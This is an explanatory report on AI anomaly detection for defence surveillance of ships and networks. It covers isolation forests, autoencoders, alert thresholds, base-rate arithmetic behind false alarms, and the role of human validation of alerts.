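# Human Validation of AI Anomaly Detectors in Defence: False Alarms, Manipulation and Opaque Outputs

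## What anomaly detectors and text monitors do in defence surveillance

Armed forces have far more ships, computer accounts and published text to watch than their staff can cover, so they use software to pick out what deserves a closer look. Much of it is anomaly detection software, which learns what ordinary activity looks like and sends an analyst whatever departs from it. A textbook example is a ship that switches off its Automatic Identification System (AIS) near an undersea cable. AIS broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and course by radio, and anyone who relies on it loses track of a ship that stops transmitting.

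In October 2025, the Irish Naval Service's LÉ *William Butler Yeats* tested Sea-Scan, a system under development at Trinity College Dublin that uses undersea cables to listen for vessels. The Irish Times reported that the ship turned off its AIS between Dublin and Holyhead and zigzagged at low speed over CeltixConnect-1, one of the main fibre-optic cables between Ireland and Britain. The Russian spy ship *Yantar* had manoeuvred in much the same way on earlier visits to Irish-controlled waters.

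An observer who had only the ship's movements would have had good reason to raise the alarm. Studying those movements further would not have corrected the mistake, because the explanation, a trial in the navy's diary, was not in the sensor data. An *anomaly* is a record or pattern that departs from what a model has learned as normal. A *threat* is an activity that is hostile or dangerous, whether or not it looks unusual. The movements of the *Yeats* were an anomaly but not a threat, so an alert about them would have been a false alarm.

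Conversely, software that models only how fishing boats move may not flag a militia boat that moves like one. In mid-August 2026 a Taiwanese reconnaissance flight found the fishing boat *Minfudingyu* 07902 more than 30 nautical miles off Taiwan's east coast, close to a Chinese coastguard cutter. According to Shephard's *Chinese maritime militia puts naval surveillance to the test*, a senior Taiwanese official identified the fishing boat as belonging to the maritime militia of the People's Liberation Army.

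Sea-Scan detects and tracks vessels, a narrower task than anomaly detection. It picks up vibrations along the fibre, "like having a microphone every 10 metres" in the words of its project lead, Marco Ruffini, and an AI program uses them to work out a vessel's size, speed and direction. In the October trial it detected the *Yeats* on every pass over the cable, told the ship apart from a small boat that the crew had hidden behind it, and registered when the *Yeats* dropped anchor. These results are encouraging for a sensor, but they come from one cooperating ship, and The Irish Times gives neither the number of passes nor a count of false detections. Trinity College Dublin makes the larger claim that the algorithms distinguish "genuine threats from background noise". The trial could not test that because it contained no threat, and a saboteur's anchor may well produce vibrations similar to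 those of the navy's.

### From sensor to commander

Suppose a tanker slows down over a cable. AIS receivers, coastal radar, satellites and perhaps an underwater microphone each record part of this, and software combines the records into a track, the ship's path over time. A model then compares the track with its *baseline*, the pattern of normal behaviour it has learned, and produces an *anomaly score*, a number that measures how far the track departs from that baseline. Different methods calculate this score differently. If the score exceeds a *threshold* set by the system's operators, the track becomes an *alert* and goes to an analyst. Otherwise, it remains one of thousands of tracks, and most likely nobody looks at it.

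The analyst now has to find out why the tanker behaved unusually, which the score does not show. There may have been a storm or an engine failure, or the tanker may have been waiting for a berth. A satellite image or a radio call may settle the question, and the analyst either closes the alert or writes a report. *Validation* here means this check of a single alert or report. The report goes to a commander, who decides whether to act. The Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a partnership of ten northern European countries led by Britain, gives a short public description of this last stage in *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024). When unusual activity is reported, JEF headquarters typically contacts the nations involved over secure lines, and the result is often closer surveillance, by ship or aircraft if necessary.

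The purpose of the whole chain is *situational awareness*, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The detector contributes mainly to the first. It can show that a tanker is over the cable and that tankers seldom stop there, but the analyst must work out what the stop means. A commander who reads only "suspicious vessel near cable" may not learn how little evidence there was for the suspicion.

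Software can select what to observe before an analyst sees any images. In November 2026 Ireland's defence minister, Helen McEntee, presented a pilot project between the Defence Forces and Ubotica, a Dublin space company whose software analyses images on board the satellite. Each new observation can help determine where the satellites look next, as the Ukrainian outlet Європейська правда reports in *Ірландія випробує супутники на базі штучного інтелекту для моніторингу морських загроз* (2026). Analysing images on board saves the time it takes to send them to the ground, but an early error can leave the analyst without the image that would have revealed it.

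### Neither a rule nor a target recogniser

Two other kinds of software produce alerts that look much the same on a screen. One is a rule-based system, in which a person writes the condition beforehand, such as "alert when a ship within five nautical miles of the cable stops transmitting". The reason for each alert is clear because it is the rule itself. But the system catches only what the person who wrote the rule thought of, and a crew that knows the rule can avoid an alert by staying six nautical miles away.

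Engineers train a target recognition model on many pictures labelled "frigate" or "tank", and it learns to assign new pictures to those classes. The Irish Times describes an example on the French army's Scorpion vehicles, which Ireland is considering, where sensors identify a target and turn the turret towards it. A recognition model classifies the object, though sometimes wrongly. An anomaly detector instead scores how unusual the object is compared with past data, which leaves open what the object is and what its crew intends.

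Working systems tend to combine fixed rules with comparisons against expected behaviour. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a commercial platform called NEPTUNE that gives every tracked vessel a continuously updated risk score and raises alerts for false AIS signals, unexpected changes of course and entry into restricted zones. A rule can detect entry into a zone, but detecting an unexpected change of course requires an estimate of the expected course. It helps an analyst who receives both types of alert in one queue to know which is which, because a zone alert can be checked against a chart in seconds, while a course alert may take an hour.

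### Why the software learns without labels

An *unsupervised detector* is a model that learns normal behaviour from data without labels saying which cases are threats, though a person may still supervise the system in use. Defence forces want such models because they have hardly any attacks to learn from. For the Baltic, *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet* (Ruitenberg, 2025) lists only the explosions at the Nord Stream gas pipeline in 2022, an incident in 2023, damage to two fibre-optic cables in November 2024, and the rupture of the Estlink 2 power cable the following month. Finland seized the tanker *Eagle S* over the rupture, suspecting that it had dragged its anchor for nearly 100 kilometres. These incidents are too few to train a model that needs thousands of labelled attacks, and investigators had not shown that all of them were deliberate.

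Acts of sabotage also differ in character and method, from a detonation in one case to a dragged anchor in another, as Eric Pouliquen, director of NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), pointed out in an interview (NATO, 2025). A model trained to detect dragged anchors would have been little use against explosives. A model of normal traffic has at least a chance of detecting a new tactic if the tactic disturbs the traffic, which divers working from a ship on its usual route would not do.

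AI also helps forces monitor more activity than their analysts could handle alone. Ireland's maritime zone is seven times the size of its land, and a crew shortage means the Naval Service can send only two of its eight ships to sea at a time. In April 2026 Commander Brian Matthews told an Irish parliamentary committee that AI helps his analysts follow suspicious ships in this zone. "We would never have enough analysts to do that level of work," he said (The Journal, *Defence Forces confirms use of AI to monitor Shadow Fleet vessels*). The workload will grow because Ireland is buying sonar for the seabed, and it intends to use AI to separate the sonar's true detections from false ones. Britain is taking a similar approach with Atlantic Net, a £90 million network of underwater sensors, uncrewed craft and AI analysis. Schuler (2026), in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines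 and Protect Undersea Cables*, expects it to operate from 2027.

All this is a good reason to let software sort the data first, but a weaker reason to trust the result. There are too few known attacks for supervised training, so developers also have little data on which to test a detector. Automation is needed because analysts are scarce, which also means that few people are available to check the alerts.

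### Ships, networks and text

Governments publish more about ship tracking than about any other use. NATO's tool is Mainsail, developed by CMRE, which staff at the alliance's Maritime Command use every day to watch over cables and pipelines. It sends them real-time alerts on anomalous vessel behaviour, according to NATO CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail* (2025) adds that the tool draws on satellite images, sonar and underwater sensors, and that analysts use it for patterns-of-life analysis, in which machine learning helps work out an area's routines so that breaks in them stand out. This describes a baseline, though neither NATO body says whether the algorithms are unsupervised. Pouliquen, who heads the centre that built Mainsail, says it "works very well" but gives no error rates. The operators' requests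 are perhaps more informative. They asked CMRE for more data sources, a way to replay a vessel's track and better management of alerts, all of which people need when their job is to check alerts.

Concrete examples of what such software flags are easier to find in civilian projects. The European Commission reports that a tool from AI-ARC, an EU research project for safety in Arctic waters, could pick out a vessel that unexpectedly slowed down or drifted off course. After the Nord Stream explosions, the project's researchers saw that the tool could also help to guard cables. A ship in distress and a ship with its anchor on a cable can both slow down and drift, so a coastguard that gets an alert has to work out whether to rescue the ship or stop it.

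On computer networks, detectors monitor log-ins, file transfers and connections between machines. A detector may learn that a supply clerk works from eight to five and opens about forty files a day, and raise an alert when the same account copies four thousand at midnight. An intruder may be using the account, the clerk may be stealing documents, or the clerk may be preparing for an audit. Insiders are harder to detect because they are authorised to log in, so the only sign is a change in habit, and habits also change with every new posting. Most published evidence on this kind of monitoring comes from corporate security centres. It should be applied to the military with caution, because companies do not have large numbers of staff leaving on six-month deployments at sea.

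The third field is open-source text, such as news, social media posts, public notices and forum messages. Some monitors apply anomaly detection to words instead of ship positions, and raise an alert when mentions of a port or a military unit jump above their usual level. Others use a language model to translate, summarise and extract claims ("warship seen off such a place"), so the analyst gets a sentence instead of the score that the other systems deliver. The sentence can be wrong because the model misread the source or because the source itself was wrong. Text also arrives late. *Reuters* reported the sighting of the *Minfudingyu* on 8 October, so a monitor that depended on the agency would have picked it up nearly eight weeks after the aircraft did.

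### Nordic Warden

The UK government has disclosed little about Nordic Warden, Britain's best-known system of this kind. The Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF) activated it around the New Year of 2025, within days of the damage to Estlink 2. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, it uses AI to assess data from a range of sources, including AIS, and calculates a risk for every ship that enters one of 22 designated zones. These include areas of the Baltic, the Kattegat, the North Sea and the Channel. If the system finds a potential risk, it tracks the ship in real time and immediately sends a warning to JEF nations and NATO allies. The operators work at Northwood, near London.

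They have also entered by name the ships they count as part of Russia's shadow fleet, the several hundred tankers used to evade sanctions on Russian oil. A ship on this watchlist gets close attention near a cable even if it is sailing normally. The *Eagle S* is the kind of ship such a list is meant to catch. But suspicion for the cable damage of November 2024 fell on a Chinese-flagged vessel, which a register of the Russian shadow fleet would presumably have left out. The system would have to flag a ship like that through its risk calculation, and the statement gives no method, threshold, number of warnings so far, false-alarm rate or estimate of misses for that calculation.

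In a written answer of 20 January 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) reproduces, the minister Lord Coaker referred to "integrated technology with logic flows to identify vessels of interest". Logic flows sound more like written rules than a learned baseline, but the phrase is vague, and the public record doesn't show whether Nordic Warden is an anomaly detector in the strict sense, let alone an unsupervised one. The name is also ambiguous. The JEF had already used it in June 2024 for about four weeks of patrols with more than 30 ships, and the minister Al Carns, in evidence to a UK Parliament committee, called Nordic Warden an exercise to increase presence and deterrence. When an official credits Nordic Warden with a success, that success may therefore be due to the ships on patrol rather than the detection technology.

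### Who has to say yes

Armed forces put a person between alert and action because the detector makes errors, opponents can manipulate it, and its output is opaque. The *Yeats* is an example of simple error, since its track was unusual and correctly measured but had an innocent cause. Manipulation is possible because much of the data comes from the people being watched. A captain can switch AIS off or broadcast a false position, and anyone can publish a text in the hope that a machine will read it. The output is opaque because an analyst cannot tell from a score of 0.93 whether the ship's speed, its route or a faulty receiver produced it. This makes the other two problems worse, because an analyst who cannot see why an alert arose will find it hard to tell an honest mistake from a planted one.

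With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an output before it takes effect. Under human supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. Scorpion's gun has a human in the loop, since a soldier still has to press the fire button. NEPTUNE allows either arrangement. When it flags a vessel as high-risk, the operator can send a drone to photograph it or let the system send one automatically. The difference matters most when staff are busy, because a supervised system goes ahead if nobody responds.

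Officials often describe the human role without saying whether anyone has to confirm an alert before it enters the operational picture. Європейська правда reports that operational decisions in Ireland's Ubotica pilot remain with the Defence Forces, so we know who sends the ship, but not whether anyone must confirm the alert first. Lord Coaker's answer on Nordic Warden refers to "appropriate human oversight" under the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, which would fit either arrangement. If a Nordic Warden warning goes out to allied capitals "immediately", an officer at Northwood may have approved it first or may be reading it at the same time as everyone else. The government doesn't specify which in either text. The difference may matter little for the decision to launch an aircraft, because somebody in a national headquarters will still have to give the order. But that person may reasonably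 assume that a colleague has already checked a warning from an allied command.

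## How an unsupervised detector decides what is unusual

Unsupervised detectors measure how far a ship's track departs from normal traffic in several ways. An isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the rest. An autoencoder compresses a record and measures how badly it rebuilds it. The choice matters to the analyst because two methods can raise quite different alerts from the same data. Researchers have tested these methods on civilian AIS archives, so their figures show how the methods behave but may not match what a naval watch centre would see.

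### The isolation forest

In 2008, most detectors built a profile of normal records and looked for whatever did not fit. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) proposed isolating the anomalies directly in *Isolation Forest*. Their baseline is just a large set of random cuts through past data.

Suppose the data are AIS records with a speed, a course and a distance from the shipping lane. The algorithm first draws a random subsample. The standard next step, as *RIFT* (2026) restates it, is to pick one feature at random, pick a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, and split the records at that value. The algorithm then keeps splitting each part in the same way until every record is alone or the process reaches a depth limit. These splits form a tree. Software grows many such trees, each from a fresh subsample. The *IsolationForest* module in Weka, a free data-mining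 package, uses 100 trees of 256 records by default.

Suppose a subsample has 255 tankers doing between 10 and 15 knots and one doing 1 knot. If the first cut is on speed, it falls at random between 1 and 15 knots, so it has a 9 in 14 chance (about 64%) of falling below 10 and separating the slow tanker from all the others. A tanker doing 12.5 knots on the usual course has many others close to it in speed and course, and may need ten cuts to separate.

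The anomaly score turns this count into a number between 0 and 1:

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here x is the record and n is the number of records in each subsample. The path length h(x) is the number of cuts between the top of a tree and where x ends up, and E[h(x)] is its average over all the trees. The term c(n) is the expected path length of a random record. *Distance approximation using Isolation Forests* (2019) gives it as 2(H − 1), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 256, c is about 10.2, so a record with an average path of 5 scores about 0.71 and one with an average of 10 scores about 0.51.

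Trees of 256 records usually stop at a depth of eight, but a record can still have a path of 10 because the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts it did not make. If four records are still together at depth eight, the correction in *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) adds about 2.2, for a path of 10.2. Stopping at that depth saves computing time and has little downside, since the method only has to be precise about records that a few cuts separate from the rest.

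*Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold. But a record with the expected path length scores 0.5, so a watch centre that used this threshold would get an alert for every record that separates even slightly faster than average. The theory offers limited help in choosing a better value. In *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, Pelletier (2024) proved that the forest is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points, but noted that its statistical properties are little understood.

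Each cut also considers only one feature, and *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) links this restriction to bias in the results. Suppose the subsample includes tankers at anchor and tankers in the lane. A speed of 1 knot is then common, and so is a position in the lane. No single cut can separate the one tanker doing 1 knot in the lane, although a cable guard would most want to know about that combination.

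### The autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a record into fewer numbers, and the decoder uses them to produce an approximation of the original. The compressed version cannot hold every detail, so training favours patterns that occur often. The decoder should therefore rebuild rare patterns poorly, and the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. The usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between each feature's real and rebuilt values, averaged over all features.

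In the following invented example, each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the model was trained on a year of tanker traffic over a cable.

| Feature | Passing tanker: real / rebuilt | Squared error | Slowing tanker: real / rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.0004 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.1600 |
| Change of course | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.0900 |
| Distance from lane | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.0004 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.0009 |
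| Time between messages | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.0001 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.0004 |
| Mean (the score) | | 0.00025 | | 0.063 |

The decoder rebuilt the slowing tanker at close to normal speed, because that is how tankers moved in the training data. The slowing tanker's score is about 250 times that of the passing tanker, and the error in speed accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. However, the feature with the largest error is not necessarily the reason the ship is behaving oddly. Squaring the errors gives extra weight to large ones. One error of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the score, while four errors of 0.1 add only 0.04 in total. A ship that is a little slow, a little off course and a little late with its messages may therefore not be flagged.

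### Whole voyages and clusters

Much of what interests an analyst happens over hours, and a sequence model processes a vessel's whole track. In *STCAD*, Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues (2026) applied a sequence model to the Danish Maritime Authority's national AIS data for 2024, which contained about 6.9 billion messages from 38,026 vessels. Just over half of the vessels were yachts and other pleasure craft.

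Their model is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models. It receives a voyage as a series of positions, speeds and courses at five-minute intervals. During training, the software hides 15% of these points and the model learns to fill them in, so it has to learn how voyages usually go. It then condenses each voyage into a list of 256 numbers, and similar voyages should get similar lists.

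A clustering algorithm called CURE sorts the voyages into groups. It takes a sample of 1,000 voyages and merges the most similar ones step by step until a chosen number of groups remains, 12 in the final setting. Twenty points represent each group. Every other voyage joins the group with the nearest such point, unless that point is more than 0.22 away, in which case the voyage counts as "noise", the study's name for an anomaly. The algorithm labelled 1.4% of voyages as noise. If that share holds for all 453,712 voyages in the cleaned data, there would be about 6,350 anomalies a year, or 17 a day. That is a manageable number to review, but other settings for the distance and the number of groups would have changed it.

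The study has no labelled incidents to check the queue against. Its main evidence is that the model's average reconstruction error was 1.5 times as high for noise voyages as for the others, which Hage and colleagues describe as a clear separation. This evidence is weak because the same network produced both the errors and the lists of numbers behind the groups, so some agreement is to be expected. One average can also be 1.5 times another even when most of the individual values overlap. The noise voyages tended to be fast and further west, and few were made by pleasure craft. It is unknown whether a coastguard would have wanted to know about any of them.

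For security work, how the data is cleaned may matter as much as the model. Hage and colleagues removed messages that reported a speed above 30 knots or whose positions implied a speed above 40. They split a voyage in two wherever a ship was silent for two hours or more, filled shorter gaps with a straight line, and discarded pieces shorter than four hours. About a third of the original 1.34 million tracks remained. These steps make sense for learning traffic patterns, but they also hide behaviour that matters for security. If a ship switches off AIS for 90 minutes over a cable, the cleaned data shows it sailing straight across, and a false position implausibly far from the previous one is deleted, so the detector cannot flag either.

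### Setting the threshold

Someone still has to decide which scores trigger an alert. Operators can score a reference period and set the threshold at a quantile of those scores, for example the 99.9th percentile, so that one record in a thousand exceeds it. They can also set an alert budget: if a watch team can check 40 alerts a day and the system scores 20,000 tracks in that time, the 40 highest-scoring tracks trigger alerts.

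Operators set the number of alerts before they know anything about the threats. If they set it at 40 a day, the system raises 40 alerts even on a day with no threats, and on a day with 60 threats it misses at least 20. How many of the 40 alerts are real depends mostly on the base rate of threats, which can't be worked out from the threshold.

Gocer, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, ran an isolation forest on 500,000 messages from a US government archive. They set its "contamination" parameter, the share of records it should treat as anomalous, to 0.001, and it flagged 498 records. They acknowledge that this number follows from the setting and is not an estimate of how many anomalies occurred.

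Once operators fix a threshold, the number of alerts can vary widely with new data. Gocer and colleagues applied the same model to the next 500,000 messages of that day in five batches of 100,000. At the preset rate, each batch should have produced about 100 alerts, but the counts were 39, 18, 2, 10 and 69. An analyst who saw alerts drop from 100 to two could not tell from the count whether traffic had become more regular or the mix of ships had changed. Recomputing the quantile every day would steady the workload but hide a real surge in anomalies.

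### Ship type and status

Circling and doubling back is normal for a trawler on a fishing ground, but a tanker doing the same would warrant a radio call. A detector with one baseline for all ships handles such cases badly. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (February 2026) tested what changes when the baseline depends on the type of vessel and its navigational status, which the crew reports as, for example, at anchor or engaged in fishing. The researchers used Norwegian satellite AIS data from 2020 for five types of fishing vessel. They cut the data into tracks of 50 messages and sorted these into 25 combinations of type and status, which they call contexts.

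Their first experiment changed only the threshold. They set it at the mean reconstruction error plus five standard deviations, calculated first across all tracks and then separately for each context. The common threshold flagged 234 of 108,220 test tracks and the separate ones flagged 292, with 156 tracks flagged by both. Using separate thresholds therefore dropped a third of the original alerts and added 136 new ones, although the model and its scores stayed the same.

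Thresholds differ between groups because some behaviour is easier to rebuild. Longliners and tuna boats under engine mostly sail straight, so their thresholds were 25% and 36% below the common one. The threshold for a group of drifting vessels was 25% above it. (The paper describes this group once as longliners not under command and once as trawlers at anchor.) The common threshold and the group thresholds flag different ships, and the study counts the differences as errors of the common threshold. This is plausible, but without labels the study cannot show which list contains more ships worth checking.

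The label "five standard deviations" also makes an alert sound more certain than it is. If the errors followed a bell curve, as the study assumes, this threshold would flag about one track in 3.5 million, but with separate thresholds it flagged about one in 370. Large errors are evidently far more common than they would be under a bell curve, so an analyst should not treat an alert as near-certain because of the label.

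The researchers then compared four models, all with separate thresholds for each context.

| Model | Design | Tracks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | One encoder and one decoder for all tracks | 292 |
| Mixture of experts | A complete autoencoder for each context | 390 |
| Contextual autoencoder | A shared encoder and a decoder for each context | 347 |
| Grouped contextual autoencoder | A shared encoder, with some contexts sharing a decoder | 352 |

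The plain autoencoder and the mixture of experts flagged 452 different tracks between them, and both flagged 230 of these, or about half. The mixture of experts and the contextual autoencoder both flagged 298 tracks. The grouped version overlapped with the contextual one by 86% while using about a fifth fewer parameters. Two watch centres monitoring the same waters with different designs would check noticeably different sets of ships.

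The study argues that the context-aware designs find the more serious cases. The 160 tracks that the mixture of experts flagged and the plain autoencoder did not were on average 71% above the threshold, while the 62 that only the plain autoencoder flagged averaged 5% above it. The 62 look borderline, but the 160 are harder to judge because a specialised autoencoder trained on few tracks may rebuild an innocent one badly. The study notes that contexts with little data are harder to train on. It covers no tankers, cargo ships or naval vessels.

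Another weakness of navigational status is that the crew reports it. A context-aware model can catch a boat that is reported as under way but moves as if it were fishing, and the study gives this mismatch as a main reason for its approach. But a crew that chooses its status also chooses the baseline the model compares its track with, and some baselines are more lenient than others.

### Where scoring breaks

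A year of unlabelled traffic includes whatever hostile ships did that year. If a survey ship loitered over a cable every month, an autoencoder may learn to rebuild that pattern along with regular ferry traffic. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which autoencoders easily rebuilt anomalies in their training data. Isolation forests have a related problem. If twenty ships loiter in the same way, the forest needs more cuts to separate any one of them than it would for a lone ship. Both problems can arise by accident, or an adversary can cause them deliberately.

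Bouman and Heskes show that an autoencoder trained on clean data can still miss anomalies, because it can rebuild some of them almost perfectly without ever having seen one. Their simplest case can be applied to ships, using two features: the speed a ship reports and the speed implied by its successive positions. When a ship reports honestly, the two are equal, so an autoencoder can compress them into their average and rebuild both from it. A ship that reports 12 knots and moves at 12 knots has an error of zero. One that reports 12 and moves at 2 is rebuilt as 7 and 7, which gives a large error and an alert. But a tanker with a reported and an implied speed of 60 knots, which no tanker can reach, also has an error of zero, the lowest possible score.

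The model has learned that the two speeds match, but its training did not require it to learn the range they fall in. Bouman and Heskes prove that this happens in every fully trained linear autoencoder, meaning one that only multiplies and adds. At any distance from the normal data, some points have an error of zero. Larger networks are not linear, but many use a component called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Beyond the edge of the training data, such a network can behave like a linear one. In tests on small artificial datasets, Bouman and Heskes found areas well outside the normal data where the error was lower than for many normal points. When the normal data formed two separate clusters, they also found low errors in the empty space between the clusters.

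Bouman and Heskes then trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for an image that it would wrongly accept. They found one that looked like none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any real training image was 8.47. This shows that the failure is possible in a more realistic network, but not how often it would occur by chance, because they searched for it deliberately. Whether it appeared depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting values, and sometimes it vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. A developer could therefore test a network, find nothing wrong and still have a faulty one. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such false acceptances before using a detector, which seems sensible, though nobody can search every possible ship track.

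Drift is a change in normal behaviour that makes a once-sound baseline out of date. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (Bhattacharya, Pichardo Vicencio and colleagues, 2026) lists weather, the seasons and economic conditions as possible influences on traffic in the Baltic. A model trained only on summer traffic may flag half the ships that detour around ice in January. Training on a full year prevents many of those false alarms, but the Danish model receives no date, so it would rate a typical January detour as equally normal in July.

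Most operators will need to retrain the detector regularly to keep its baseline current, but retraining also adds any hostile behaviour that develops slowly to the baseline. If a foreign ship comes a little closer to a cable each month, each new baseline will include last month's visits. Operators can keep an old baseline and score new tracks against both, but this produces more alerts.

Some errors come from information the model never receives. The Danish study left out vessel type because the field was often empty, so its model cannot learn that a course suits a trawler better than a tanker. Adding type and status would help with that, but it would not have explained why the *William Butler Yeats* zigzagged over the cable, because the reason lay in the navy's plans for the day.

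### Judging a detector without labels

Developers need labelled data to count false alarms and misses. Without it, they can inspect the flagged tracks on a map, as many studies do, but the detector selects for strange tracks, so the ones it flags will nearly always look strange. They also can't find misses this way, because the detector didn't flag them.

Gocer and colleagues propose to fill this gap with the Maritime Anomaly Detection Quality Index (MADQI), which averages four components. Their isolation forest scored 80.37% on it.

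| Component | What it measures | Raw value | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly rate consistency | How close the flagged share is to the preset share | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Physical plausibility | How much higher the speeds, distances and time gaps of flagged records are than those of the rest | 88.3 | 0.672 |
| Score separation | The gap between the average scores of flagged and other records, in standard deviations | 5.74 | 0.636 |
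| Extreme case evidence | How much larger the biggest position jumps are among flagged records | 546 | 1.000 |

The component scores depend heavily on the rescaling. Each raw value Q becomes 1 − e^(−Q/τ), where τ is the lower quartile of that component's values in the five test batches. A component whose raw value equals τ therefore gets 0.632. Score separation got 0.636, which shows only that its value on the whole test set was about the same as in one of the weaker batches. The rate component's result is even odder, because its rescaled value was 0.907 although the model flagged 138 records where the preset rate implied 500.

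Gocer and colleagues also want the index to allow objective comparison between models, but as they define it, it cannot do this reliably. If a second detector separated the scores only a tenth as well in every batch and on the test set as a whole, its τ would also be a tenth as large, so Q/τ and the final value would be the same as for the first detector. Using one fixed τ for all detectors would correct this particular fault.

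The components are also partly circular, which is a deeper problem. The forest received speed, distance and time gap as inputs and flagged records with extreme values, so the flagged records are, as expected, extreme on those three measures. Their average score must also differ from that of the other records, because they were flagged for having scores past the threshold.

One of the ten records that the study classes as extreme may show only ordinary sailing. A ship off the US east coast "jumped" 74 kilometres between two messages that were 6,864 seconds apart. That works out at 21 knots, close to the 20.2 knots the ship had reported. Most likely it sailed steadily on for nearly two hours while no receiver picked it up. It may also have switched off its AIS, which a coastguard might want to check, but the size of the jump is no evidence of that.

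Gocer and colleagues' raw values are still useful for routine monitoring because they can show that the alert rate has shifted between batches or that flagged records no longer stand out physically. They don't measure precision or misses, and a faulty receiver that scattered positions across the map could well raise the index. Gocer and colleagues leave validation against expert labels to future work. The experts would have to examine unflagged tracks as well as flagged ones, and because threats are so rare, they might review many thousands of ordinary voyages before finding one miss.

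## Why most alerts are false and some threats raise none

Threats are so rare that developers struggle to test a detector on them. For the same reason, most alerts from even a good detector are false.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose a watch centre's detector scores 20,000 ship tracks a day, 10 of which belong to real threats. It raises an alert on 90% of the threats and 1% of the harmless tracks, so it flags nine threats and misses one. It also flags about 200 of the 19,990 harmless tracks. The analysts therefore get about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real. *Precision*, the share of alerts that concern real threats, is about 4%.

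The general formula is:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the *base rate*, the share of all tracks that are threats (0.05% in the example), d is the share of threats that raise an alert, and f is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless tracks that raise one. Better detection barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 10 threats with the same false-alarm rate would still have a precision below 5%. To reach 50%, the centre would have to cut false alarms to 9 a day, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, or one harmless track in 2,200.

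The detectors in the previous section flag far more traffic than the required rate allows. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of tracks that a detector flags is roughly its false-alarm rate. The plain autoencoder for Norwegian fishing vessels flagged 0.27% of tracks with its separate thresholds, six times the required rate, and the Danish model flagged 1.4% of voyages, about thirty times the required rate. Operators could set stricter thresholds, but they would then miss some real threats.

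Ten threats a day is also a generous assumption. If the centre watches for cable sabotage and there is one attempt a month, the same detector produces about 6,700 alerts for every one that flags a real attempt. In the original example, an alert still raises the probability of a threat from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23, which justifies looking at the ship but not assuming that it is hostile. Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because software that never raised an alert would classify 99.95% of the tracks correctly.

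Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to software that detects intrusions into computer networks. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging a test result. If a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make about a third of the alerts false. At 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers write more log records, while intrusions probably don't increase at the same pace.

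His numbers are assumptions, and he acknowledged that they suit some anomaly detectors less well. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks, or a ship that loiters for days, leaves far more than ten records, which gives the software more chances to detect them. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the developer states whether it applies to single messages, whole tracks or a ship's behaviour over a month. A rate of one per cent would produce 200 alerts if applied to 20,000 tracks, but tens of thousands if applied to the millions of AIS messages behind those tracks.

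### Why deployment is harder than publication

Ten years after Axelsson's work, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations were using them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training data than at finding something new, and that its successful commercial uses mostly need only that kind of recognition.

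The consequences of mistakes also differ. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, whereas every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods, so harmless departures from a baseline are common. They described a "semantic gap" between the detector's output, which shows that something is unusual, and what the operator needs to know, which is whether it is an attack. Finally, researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing detectors, so a good published result gave little evidence of how a detector would perform on a particular organisation's network.

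They studied network traffic, but most of this also applies to ships. Normal ship traffic varies too, and an anomaly score does not show why a tanker slowed down.

### What security centres have measured

Navies have not published precision figures for their ship detectors. The best evidence comes from security operations centres, most of them civilian, where analysts check alerts from an organisation's computer systems.

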